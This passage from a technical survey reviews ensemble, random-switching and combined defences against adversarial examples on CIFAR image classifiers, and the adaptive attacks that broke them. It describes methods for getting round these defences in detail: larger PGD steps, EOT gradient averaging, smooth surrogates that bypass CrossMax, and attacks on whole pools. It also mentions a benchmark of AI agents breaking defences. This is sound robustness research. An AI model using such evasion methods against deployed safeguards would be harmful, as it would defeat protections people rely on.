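The single networks in Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments have robust accuracies between 42% and 49% on CIFAR-10, far below the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues' vision transformer. IAT lowered the adversarial risk of these networks by 5% to 7% of its original value. The same proportional reduction would add about 1.3 to 1.6 points to the robust accuracy of a network with a risk of 25%.

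The actual gain could be smaller. When Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was attacked, more than a quarter of its errors were on images that people could no longer recognise either. Switching can't help when every good classifier would reject the original label. As networks improve, such images make up a larger share of the remaining errors, so switching can correct fewer of them.

A gain of about 1.5 points is also smaller than the gap Debenedetti and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce a published result. Confirming the gain would require training several pools and several single networks, which would take a great deal of compute at this size.

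## Ensembles trained so that their members fail differently

Random switching gains little from networks that differ only in their starting weights, because one perturbation often fools several of them. Averaging the networks' outputs doesn't solve this either. *Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of ordinary networks trained separately on the same data. Under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), a deterministic ensemble of three networks kept 1.5% accuracy and one of eight kept 3.2%.

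Several groups therefore changed the training so that the members would have different weak points. They designed their methods for deterministic ensembles, but a defender can also pick one of the resulting networks at random for each query.

### Four training methods

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), from 2019, trains the networks in an ensemble to give different probabilities to the wrong classes. Suppose two networks each give a cat picture a 90% probability of being a cat. ADP's training objective is worst if both give the remaining 10% to "dog", and best if one gives it to "dog" and the other to "ship". A perturbation that makes one network answer "dog" should then be less likely to have the same effect on the other. But ADP controls only the outputs on training images, not how these outputs change under attack.

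*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) introduced gradient alignment loss (GAL), which penalises networks when the gradients an attacker follows point in similar directions. The loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The more networks an ensemble has, the less their gradients can all point away from each other. With M networks, the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients can't fall below −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two networks, −0.5 for three and −0.14 for eight. Gradients of equal length that reach this limit add up to zero, which leaves averaged PGD with no direction to follow. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, warn that training for dissimilar gradients can therefore make a randomised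 ensemble appear more robust than it is.

TRS (transferability reduced smooth), from 2021, trains the networks in an ensemble to be smooth and to have different gradients. A gradient describes a network only near the current image, so two gradients at right angles there may line up a few steps later. TRS therefore also penalises large gradients, which makes each network smoother (Deng and Mu, 2023, *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*). Bounds derived for TRS show that low transfer requires both varied gradients and smoothness.

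Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, instead train each network to resist features that fool the others:

1. Choose one network, A, and two training images, such as a cat and a ship.
2. Perturb the cat picture within the budget until one of A's internal layers responds to it much as it does to the ship. A person still sees a cat.
3. Train the other networks to label this picture "cat".
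4. Repeat with each of the other networks in the role of A.

The other networks learn to ignore the faint patterns that A associates with ships. But A never trains on the examples made against itself, a gap that BAT's partner network also had. DVERGE is also slow to train, because every network has to learn from every other one. Cai and colleagues report training times of 13.5 hours for three ResNet-20s and 49.3 hours for eight, compared with 4.2 hours for adversarially training one.

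They also cite accuracies for three of the methods on CIFAR-10, under the same white-box attack at 0.01:

| Networks in the ensemble | Trained separately | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 9.6% | 11.4% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 11.8% | 31.7% | 48.9% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 12.0% | 37.0% | 57.9% |

DVERGE did best at every size and gained nine points with each increase in size. However, the attack's budget was less than a third of the usual 8/255.

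### Three ensembles under adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. Three were ensembles:

| Defence | Original accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
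| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Below 5% at 0.031 |

The ADP paper's evaluation used only ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so an attack that started at one edge of the allowed range could get no further than the middle. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem because PGD did more damage when it started from the original image than from a random point, although a random start is usually at least as strong.

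Tripling the step size cut ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. On the images the model still classified correctly, the group used an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, then to 0% after several repetitions.

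EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. One has full precision, while the other two round their activations to 2 bits and their weights to 4 and 2 bits respectively. This rounding blocks ordinary gradients. The EMPIR paper included an approximate gradient but didn't analyse attacks designed for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, compared with 40 steps in the original test. The two accuracies in the table are for different perturbation budgets, so their difference doesn't measure the effect of the new attack. But the new attack reduced accuracy further with less than a third of the budget, so the original test was clearly too weak.

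In the error-correcting ensemble, each network learns a different way to sort the ten classes into two groups, and the pattern of their answers identifies the class. The original evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than about 10%. The impossible result came from a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials in the loss calculation. Replacing it with a more stable loss lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts, lowered it to below 5%.

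Varied networks could still be useful despite these results. Tramèr and colleagues say some versions of the techniques may improve robustness, but the original tests did not provide good evidence for it.

### DVERGE with random switching

DVERGE looked more promising because its networks resisted adversarial examples made against one another well. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three publicly released DVERGE ResNet-20s and drew each with equal probability. When they attacked one network with PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, but the other two kept about 87% accuracy on the same images. An attacker who targeted only one network would therefore leave the ensemble with an accuracy of about (0 + 87 + 87) / 3, or 58%.

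Averaged PGD at 8/255 lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, close to the 45.66% that a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept under PGD. ARC, which attacks the members one by one, lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 14.88%.

The average accuracy of 14.88% under ARC means that a single perturbation fooled all three networks on at least 55% of the images, counting any they misclassified without an attack. On every other image, at least one network was still right, which adds at least a third of a correct answer to the average, so these images made up at most 45% of the total.

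Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same weakness in ensembles of three ResNet-20s trained with ADP and with TRS. The networks resisted each other's adversarial examples but not their own, and ARC was a stronger attack than averaged PGD at the tested budgets. The difference was large for TRS, as it was for DVERGE.

### Why low transfer was misleading

A transfer test never searches for one perturbation that fools both networks, so it can miss one that exists.

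Suppose an image consists of two numbers, u and v, which both start at zero, and the attacker can change each by at most 1. Two networks label the image correctly as long as their scores are positive:

- Network A has the score 1 − 1.5u − v.
- Network B has the score 1 − 1.5u + v.

| Perturbation (u, v) | Score of A | Score of B | Networks fooled | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), strongest against A | −1.5 | 0.5 | A | 1.09 |
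| (1, −1), strongest against B | 0.5 | −1.5 | B | 1.09 |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | Both | 0.97 |

The measured transfer between these networks is zero in both directions, but changing u alone fools both. The strongest attack on A also raises v, which increases A's confidence in the wrong answer but keeps B's answer correct.

Averaged PGD can also miss the shared perturbation, because the average loss is higher at (1, 1) and (1, −1) than at (1, 0). From almost any random start, the attack would move towards one of those two corners.

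A transfer test is especially uninformative for DVERGE because it uses the same kind of example as the training, in which each network learns to resist examples made against one other network at a time. The high scores show that the training achieved its immediate aim, but DVERGE never trains the networks on perturbations optimised to fool all of them.

### Many paths in one network

Ensemble-in-One extends DVERGE's training to many models without storing each one separately. Cai and colleagues build a random gated network by replacing each convolutional layer with a block that holds two copies of the layer, each with its own weights. A random gate opens one copy at a time. ResNet-20 has 19 such blocks, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible paths.

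At each training step, the method draws three random paths, makes adversarial examples against each, and trains the other two on them, as DVERGE does. Two random paths share about half their gated layers, so an example made against one also partly attacks the other. This should make the training more like ordinary adversarial training than DVERGE's is, although Cai and colleagues did not measure this effect separately.

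HRS also builds many paths from interchangeable parts, but it draws a new path for every query, whereas Ensemble-in-One uses randomness only during training. After training, the defender picks one path, briefly trains it on clean images, and uses it for every query, so the defence takes no more computation per query than a single network. Training a ResNet-20 this way took 10.9 hours, less than DVERGE needed for three networks. The choice of path made little difference to robust accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.46 points across eight random paths from one ResNet-20.

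Cai and colleagues present Ensemble-in-One as an alternative to adversarial training and don't combine the two. The table gives their results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. The attacker made perturbations on other networks using PGD at 8/255. An image counted as correct only if the defence classified all ten perturbed versions of it correctly.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attacks |
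|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, budget 0.03 | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.01 | 61.6% | 49.7% |
| DVERGE, three networks | 70.4% | 46.4% |
| Ensemble-in-One, one path | 65.5% | 51.7% |

The selected path beat both adversarially trained networks on both measures, which is a good result against an attacker who has no access to the weights. But DVERGE's networks also resisted transferred examples well and still failed almost completely when attacked directly. The table therefore doesn't show that Ensemble-in-One could replace adversarial training against a white-box attacker.

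### Combining varied training with adversarial training

The natural response to DVERGE's failure is to also train each network on attacks against itself. This adversarial training would make the individual networks robust, and diversity training would keep them from sharing their remaining weaknesses.

Jasser and Garibay's method and BARRE both pursued these aims together, with little gain over adversarial training alone.

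Deng and Mu developed an add-on for existing ensemble defences, called interactive global adversarial training (iGAT). It continues the training of an existing ensemble as follows:

1. Attack the whole ensemble with PGD.
2. Rank the networks by the probability that each gives to the correct label of the attacked image.
3. Randomly assign the image to one network for training, with higher-ranked networks more likely to get it. With three networks, the chances are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.
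4. If the ensemble misclassifies an image, apply an extra penalty to the most confident wrong prediction among its networks.

Giving hard examples to the networks that already handle them best makes each network more specialised. In a test with ADP on CIFAR-10, the complete method kept 46.25% accuracy under PGD. Assigning the images uniformly at random lowered this to 42.60%, and favouring the weakest networks lowered it to 41.31%. Removing the extra penalty from the complete method lowered accuracy to 42.32%.

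The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for deterministic ensembles of eight ResNet-20s, averaged over five runs. PGD used 20 steps.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.15% | 12.32% | 9.10% |
| GAL | 80.85% | 41.72% | 36.76% |
| ADP | 82.14% | 39.63% | 35.53% |
| ADP with iGAT | 84.96% | 46.27% | 40.36% |
| DVERGE | 85.12% | 41.39% | 39.20% |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 85.48% | 42.53% | 39.48% |

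The ADP ensemble had probably been adversarially trained before iGAT was applied, since it kept 35.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced the original ADP's accuracy to zero with less than a third of the budget. The other ensembles may also have been adversarially trained, in which case the DVERGE row would test DVERGE combined with adversarial training.

Deng and Mu report improvements of up to 17% relative to the original accuracy. In absolute terms, the largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, for ADP under PGD. Under AutoAttack, iGAT added 4.8 points to ADP and only 0.3 to DVERGE. On CIFAR-100, it added 1.3 points to DVERGE but lowered the accuracy of another method, CLDL, by 1.2 points.

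The best ensemble, ADP with iGAT, was barely more robust under PGD than Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained ResNet-20, which kept 45.66% accuracy. The ensemble's clean accuracy was nine points higher, but it took eight times as much computation per query. A single MobileNetV1 kept 49.23% accuracy under PGD with less than half the ensemble's computation. The two groups trained their networks differently, so small differences mean little, but the comparison does not suggest that training members to fail differently raises robustness beyond what a larger network can achieve.

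### What the error theory assumes

Deng and Mu also give a theoretical reason why an ensemble should beat a single network. Their theorem concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two similar examples from different classes. A network that labels one correctly tends to give the other the same label, which is wrong.

The theorem assumes that networks are more confident when they are right. Suppose one network gives a cat picture an 80% probability of "cat", while another gives it 40% for "cat" and 60% for "dog". The average is 60% for "cat", so the ensemble classifies the picture correctly.

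Let p be the probability that a network labels one example of a pair correctly with high confidence and gives the other the same label with less confidence. The proof gives these error rates on ambiguous pairs for one network and for an ensemble of two:

$$r_1 = 1 - p + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2, \qquad r_2 = 1 - 3p^2 + 3p^3 - \tfrac{3}{4}p^4$$

At p = 0.5, the error rate is 62.5% for one network and 57.8% for an ensemble of two. At p = 0.4, the ensemble does slightly worse than the single network, at 69.3% compared with 68%. The two rates cross at about p = 0.425, so the theorem requires p to be at least that high.

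An attacker can violate the assumption about confidence by making one network confidently wrong. The formulas also don't account for how often the two networks fail together, although joint failures limit real ensembles. The theorem therefore explains how averaging can correct mild, separate mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker who targets both networks at once. It covers only two simple networks whose outputs the defender combines, so it doesn't apply to random switching.

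Deng and Mu's experiments use deterministic ensembles too, but one comparison suggests how much the members depend on each other. Besides averaging the networks' probabilities, they tried scoring each class by the highest probability any network gave it, which lets one confidently wrong network decide the answer. Under AutoAttack, this lowered GAL's accuracy from 36.76% to 9.26%, but DVERGE's only from 39.20% to 35.15%. GAL seems to depend on averaging to outweigh individual networks' mistakes, and random switching would remove that protection.

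## Combining defences of different kinds

The AdvMS paper argues that the parts of a combined defence should have different sources of robustness. AdvMS is a limited test of this principle, because adversarial training and switching depend on the same trained weights. Image filters, detectors, random noise and unusual architectures have less in common, so combining them should work better if the principle is right. Several such combinations appeared to be much more robust, but most of the gains disappeared when attackers treated the combination as a single system. The largest remaining claimed gain is based on tests with attacks that target at most two parts at a time.

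### Joining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They tested three combinations that try to detect and reject adversarial examples, so an attacker must both change the model's answer and escape detection.

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed by a median filter. It rejects the image if the class probabilities for any two versions differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few.
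- Specialists+1 combines one network that knows all ten classes with 20 specialists that each know only some of them. Disagreement among the networks is a sign of an attack.
- The third combination joins three detectors from different research groups. One examines the image, one examines the classifier's inner layers, and one is a statistical test on the last hidden layer. The system rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

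He et al. attacked each combination by minimising a single loss, the sum of the squared size of the change to the input and a penalty for failing to fool the system. For specialists+1, the penalty covers the general network and every specialist whose classes include the attacker's target class.

For the three detectors, they built a classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". Its score is the highest ordinary class score multiplied by D + 1. D is the highest detector output, which is positive when any detector flags the image. If the top ordinary class scores 5 and D is 0.3, "adversarial" scores 6.5 and the classifier chooses it. If D is −0.2, "adversarial" scores 4 and the classifier chooses the ordinary class. An attack that makes this classifier choose a wrong class among the original ten therefore evades all three detectors.

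The attack on feature squeezing needed another adjustment, because rounding the colours removes the gradient. It followed gradients through only the original and smoothed copies, then checked whether each new image also passed the full test.

The attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average change they needed, as a straight-line (ℓ2) distance.

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Combination |
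|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, defeating feature squeezing required 23% more change to the image than defeating colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it required less, which is odd, because a misclassified image that passes the combined test should nearly always be misclassified after colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. All the distances in the table are therefore upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

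The three detectors raised the required change by about 60%, but it was still tiny. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, almost ten times the required change.

These detectors did respond differently to attacks. Examples made against the statistical test fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, although examples made against either of the others fooled the statistical test more than 90% of the time. Yet fooling all three took only slightly more change to the input than fooling the strongest one. As with DVERGE, low transfer of attacks between parts poorly predicted how well the parts worked together.

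These results count against the hope that enough weak defences will make a strong one. They don't refute AdvMS's principle, because an attacker could beat each part of the tested combinations separately with small changes, while AdvMS at least includes adversarial training, which holds up by itself. *ATHENA* (2020) still proposed letting many weak defences vote, each of them a classifier trained on images altered in a particular way. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) ran adaptive attacks on an ensemble of image transformations and found that it did not provide the expected robustness.

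### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined more parts and reported far better results. For CIFAR-10, the defence works as follows:

1. It shrinks each 32-pixel-wide image to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges the copies again, and stacks all four versions into one input with 12 colour channels.
2. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour.
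3. A small linear classifier on each inner layer of the network makes its own prediction.
4. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions into one answer.

The inner-layer predictions are useful because attacks don't affect all layers equally. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final answer of a 152-layer network, the classifiers on earlier layers still mostly predicted the right class. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on the middle and late ones.

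CrossMax is meant to stop one very confident wrong prediction from deciding the answer, as it can when the defence averages the scores. In this invented example, an attacker has fooled the third of three predictors on a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Predictor 3 (fooled) | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
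| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −1 |

CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of its scores, which turns the three scores for "dog" into −2, −1 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores and takes the median for each class. This method picks "cat", although averaging would pick "dog". For inner layers, the defence uses the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

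Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried CrossMax on ten ordinary networks. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 22% with CrossMax, compared with 4% with a plain median. The gain may reflect real robustness, or CrossMax may have made the attacker's gradient less useful.

The next table gives the accuracies they reported at 8/255 against the version of AutoAttack for random defences. The adversarially trained versions learned from one-step FGSM examples.

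| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions with random changes | 41.4% | 46.9% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| The same with inner-layer predictions | 53.1% | 67.9% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Each added part raised the score, and adversarial training raised it further, as AdvMS's principle predicts. But the CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so the 78.1% has a margin of error of about seven points.

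### What hid the gradients

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that these scores were far too high. (This is a different group from the one behind MRBoost, and it includes Croce and Hein, the designers of AutoAttack.)

They first checked whether the original attack could have worked. A plot of the loss around an image showed tall spikes in every direction, where a gradient attack can get stuck. Holding the random choices fixed removed most of the spikes. They also ran a test in which the evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image has a known adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should find nearly all of them, but the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

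CrossMax was the other obstacle. In the example above, the final score for "dog" comes from predictor 2. Slightly raising predictor 1's score for "dog" doesn't change the final score, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient that raising it would help. After a few steps, a different predictor may supply the final score, which changes the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had considered these changes a strength of the design.

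Zhang and colleagues worked around both obstacles. They computed perturbations on a copy of the defence that averages the predictions instead of using CrossMax, then tested them on the real defence. They also averaged many random gradients per step, as in EOT. The table shows how accuracy fell with each added change.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
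| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, a different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second adaptive attack started by allowing perturbations up to three times the permitted size and gradually shrank them to the limit, which made promising directions easier to find.

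On CIFAR-10, 10.9% is barely better than guessing, which would give 10%. On CIFAR-100, guessing would give only 1%, so the defence has some robustness there, but less than a third as much as the best adversarially trained network.

Zhang and colleagues attacked networks they had trained with the released code, using 100 test images. They could not attack the adversarially trained versions because those were not public. Those versions are probably more robust, since adversarial training should protect the underlying network. But one-step training can itself distort gradients, which is another reason to doubt the 78.1%.

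### A mistake in the attack, and a reply

The first version of the re-evaluation made the opposite error, reporting accuracy that was too low, near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to a bug in the attack. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and in each round it measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. The perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds, 31/255 after four and up to 160/255 by the end.

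Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the accuracies above come from their corrected version. Their new attack saves its finished images to disk, and a separate program then checks them against the original images and the original defence.

Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. He tested a stronger version of the defence that used all 54 layer predictions, so this result doesn't contradict the 13.6%. It is also well below the 48% in the original paper.

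Fort's second objection is that some of the successful attacks also fool people. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose the same wrong classes as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is the label ceiling again, and it is a fair objection to the benchmark, but two images can't show how common the problem is. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, attacks made about 7% of the test images unrecognisable or misleading. A similar share here would explain little of the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10.

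### Choosing the mix by game theory

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, offer the best case for mixing different kinds of defence. Their method, GaME, sets up the same sort of game as MTDeep, but with published defences in place of ordinary networks and with attacks adapted to them. For CIFAR-10 they used seven defences:

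- BaRT-1 and BaRT-5, which apply one or five random transformations to the image;
- a ResNet and a vision transformer with "friendly" adversarial training, which stops each training attack soon after it fools the network;
- two spiking networks, whose units pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values;
- Trash is Treasure, which attacks its own input using one network and then classifies the result with another that has learned from such images.

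They attacked each defence separately and each of the 21 possible pairs. The pair attack, called MAGE, follows a weighted sum of the two defences' gradients and adjusts the weights during the attack. For a randomised defence, it averages several gradients, as EOT does. A second version of MAGE targets systems that reject suspicious images.

The results form a payoff table, with a row for each attack and a column for each defence. Each entry r is the defence's accuracy under that attack. The defender then chooses the drawing probabilities λ that make the worst row as good as possible:

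$$\max_{\lambda}\; \min_{a}\; \sum_{d} \lambda_d\, r_{d,a}$$

The solution uses five of the seven defences. The table shows some of the rows, with the probability of drawing each defence in brackets. The last column is the weighted average.

| Target of the attack | BaRT-5 (23.6%) | ResNet (36.5%) | Transformer (3.5%) | Spiking 1 (27.0%) | Spiking 2 (9.4%) | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 87.0% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.9% |
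| BaRT-5 | 17.0% | 84.5% | 94.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Spiking 1 | 86.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 62.9% |
| ResNet and transformer | 62.5% | 52.0% | 40.5% | 62.5% | 54.5% | 57.1% |
| BaRT-5 and spiking 1 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% | 0.5% | 83.5% | 56.5% |

Rathbun and colleagues report 56.37% accuracy for this mix under the worst attack, compared with 45% for the best single defence, the adversarially trained ResNet. Drawing all seven defences equally often gave 51.64%. The mix was also about four points more accurate than the ResNet on clean images. When several defences could vote on each image, accuracy under attack rose to 62.94%.

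The paper's headline gain of 37.3 points comes from a version that can also reject images. This version scored 82.31%, but that score counts rejecting an attacked image as a success, so it is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. The same version labelled only about 83% of clean images correctly.

### How much rests on the attack set

The gain from mixing depends almost entirely on perturbations failing to transfer between defences. When an attacker targets each of the five defences directly, they keep 17%, 45%, 28.5%, 0% and 1% accuracy, which averages 21.5% when weighted by how often the mix uses each one. By Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' formula, the other 35 points of the mix's accuracy must come from the matching penny gap, the benefit of forcing the attacker to use one perturbation against all five. The largest such gap in Dbouk and Shanbhag's pools was 7.6 points.

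Defences this different may share fewer weak points. The arithmetic that showed the BAT result was impossible doesn't rule out 56.37% here. But the attacks were too limited to establish a gap of 35 points.

The attacker uses the same attack on every image, as in MTDeep's game. If two attacks each fool the mix 44% of the time, but partly on different images, an attacker who chooses the better one for each image succeeds more than 44% of the time. AutoAttack makes this choice automatically.

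No attack targeted more than two of the mix's five defences at once. Rathbun and colleagues found that MAGE did not scale well beyond two. When they tried it on three undefended networks, the networks kept 63.3%, 31.6% and 45.5% accuracy. Undefended networks usually fall to almost zero accuracy at this budget, so these figures suggest that the attack was weak.

Even the attacks on pairs may have been too weak. BaRT-5 kept 17% accuracy when the attack targeted it alone and 60% when the attack also had to fool a spiking network. MAGE took 40 steps and averaged four random gradients per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged up to 100 against the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

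The rejecting version's score can depend heavily on the attack. A detector made of two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks scored 60.4% under MAGE but 10.4% under the version of MAGE designed for detectors.

If an attacker could always find one perturbation that fooled every vulnerable defence at once, the mix's robustness would be only the 21.5% average, less than half that of the ResNet alone. The true figure could be anywhere from 21.5% to 56.37%, or somewhat lower if better attacks also weaken the individual defences. An ARC-style attack on all five defences, run on each image, would narrow this range considerably.

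### Robustness and obstruction

AdvMS's principle concerns whether the parts of a defence have different sources of robustness, but some parts aren't a source of robustness at all. An adversarially trained network still gives many correct answers when an attacker targets it directly. Colour rounding and CrossMax mainly make it harder to compute a perturbation that fools the network. Both effects raise the accuracy measured in a standard test, so the test can't distinguish them.

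An attacker can often tell whether part of a defence removes adversarial examples or only hides them by replacing that part with a smoother substitute, computing the perturbation on the modified defence, and trying it on the real one. When CrossMax was replaced by an average in this way, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 21 points, which showed that CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is less informative, because the substitute may have been poor.

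Obstruction has some value because averaging 100 gradients takes about 100 times the computation per step, which might deter an attacker with few resources. But an attacker can compute a perturbation once and then reuse it. Obstruction also makes a defence harder to evaluate. Adding an obstructing part to an adversarially trained network may raise measured accuracy even if the combination is less robust than the network alone, as happened with thermometer encoding.

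Random switching complicates the distinction, because a model that fails under direct attack can still be useful in a pool if few perturbations fool both it and the other models. GaME relies on this when it sends 36% of queries to spiking networks that have almost no robustness of their own. Only an attack on the whole pool can show whether such a model helps, and the weaker the model, the more the estimate of its value depends on the strength of that attack.

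AdvMS is less exposed to this problem than GaME, because all its members are adversarially trained.

### How reliable current claims are

New defences have a poor record. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. Zhang and colleagues say that all empirical defences of this kind have ended up broken, except those based on adversarial training. They broke the ensemble everything everywhere defence without any new technique, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with thirteen earlier defences.

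A defence may have no published break only because no one has tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider breaking one more defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover many defences that share a flaw.

Outsiders also have trouble running the code. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code and spent a few hours trying to get each one working. They could reproduce only 46. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, so they don't show that the papers were wrong, but an independent test of most published defences would begin with days of repair work.

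AutoAdvExBench uses these papers to test whether AI agents can break defences automatically. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of a set of simplified textbook versions. Another agent broke 75% of the textbook versions but only 13% of the real ones. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the state of the code, so a defence that survives such an agent isn't necessarily robust. The agents date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. If they do, it could become practical to routinely run adaptive attacks on defences that nobody currently bothers to attack.

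*Position* (2025) argues that research on adversarial attacks against language models is making no progress. It describes progress as slow even on small image perturbations and attributes this to evaluations that lack rigour. It predicts that evaluation will be harder for language models, where researchers have no equally clear definition of a successful attack. Small image perturbations have a precise budget and a correct label for every image, yet published estimates of one defence's accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 48% to nearly zero within a few months, and the highest and lowest estimates were both wrong.
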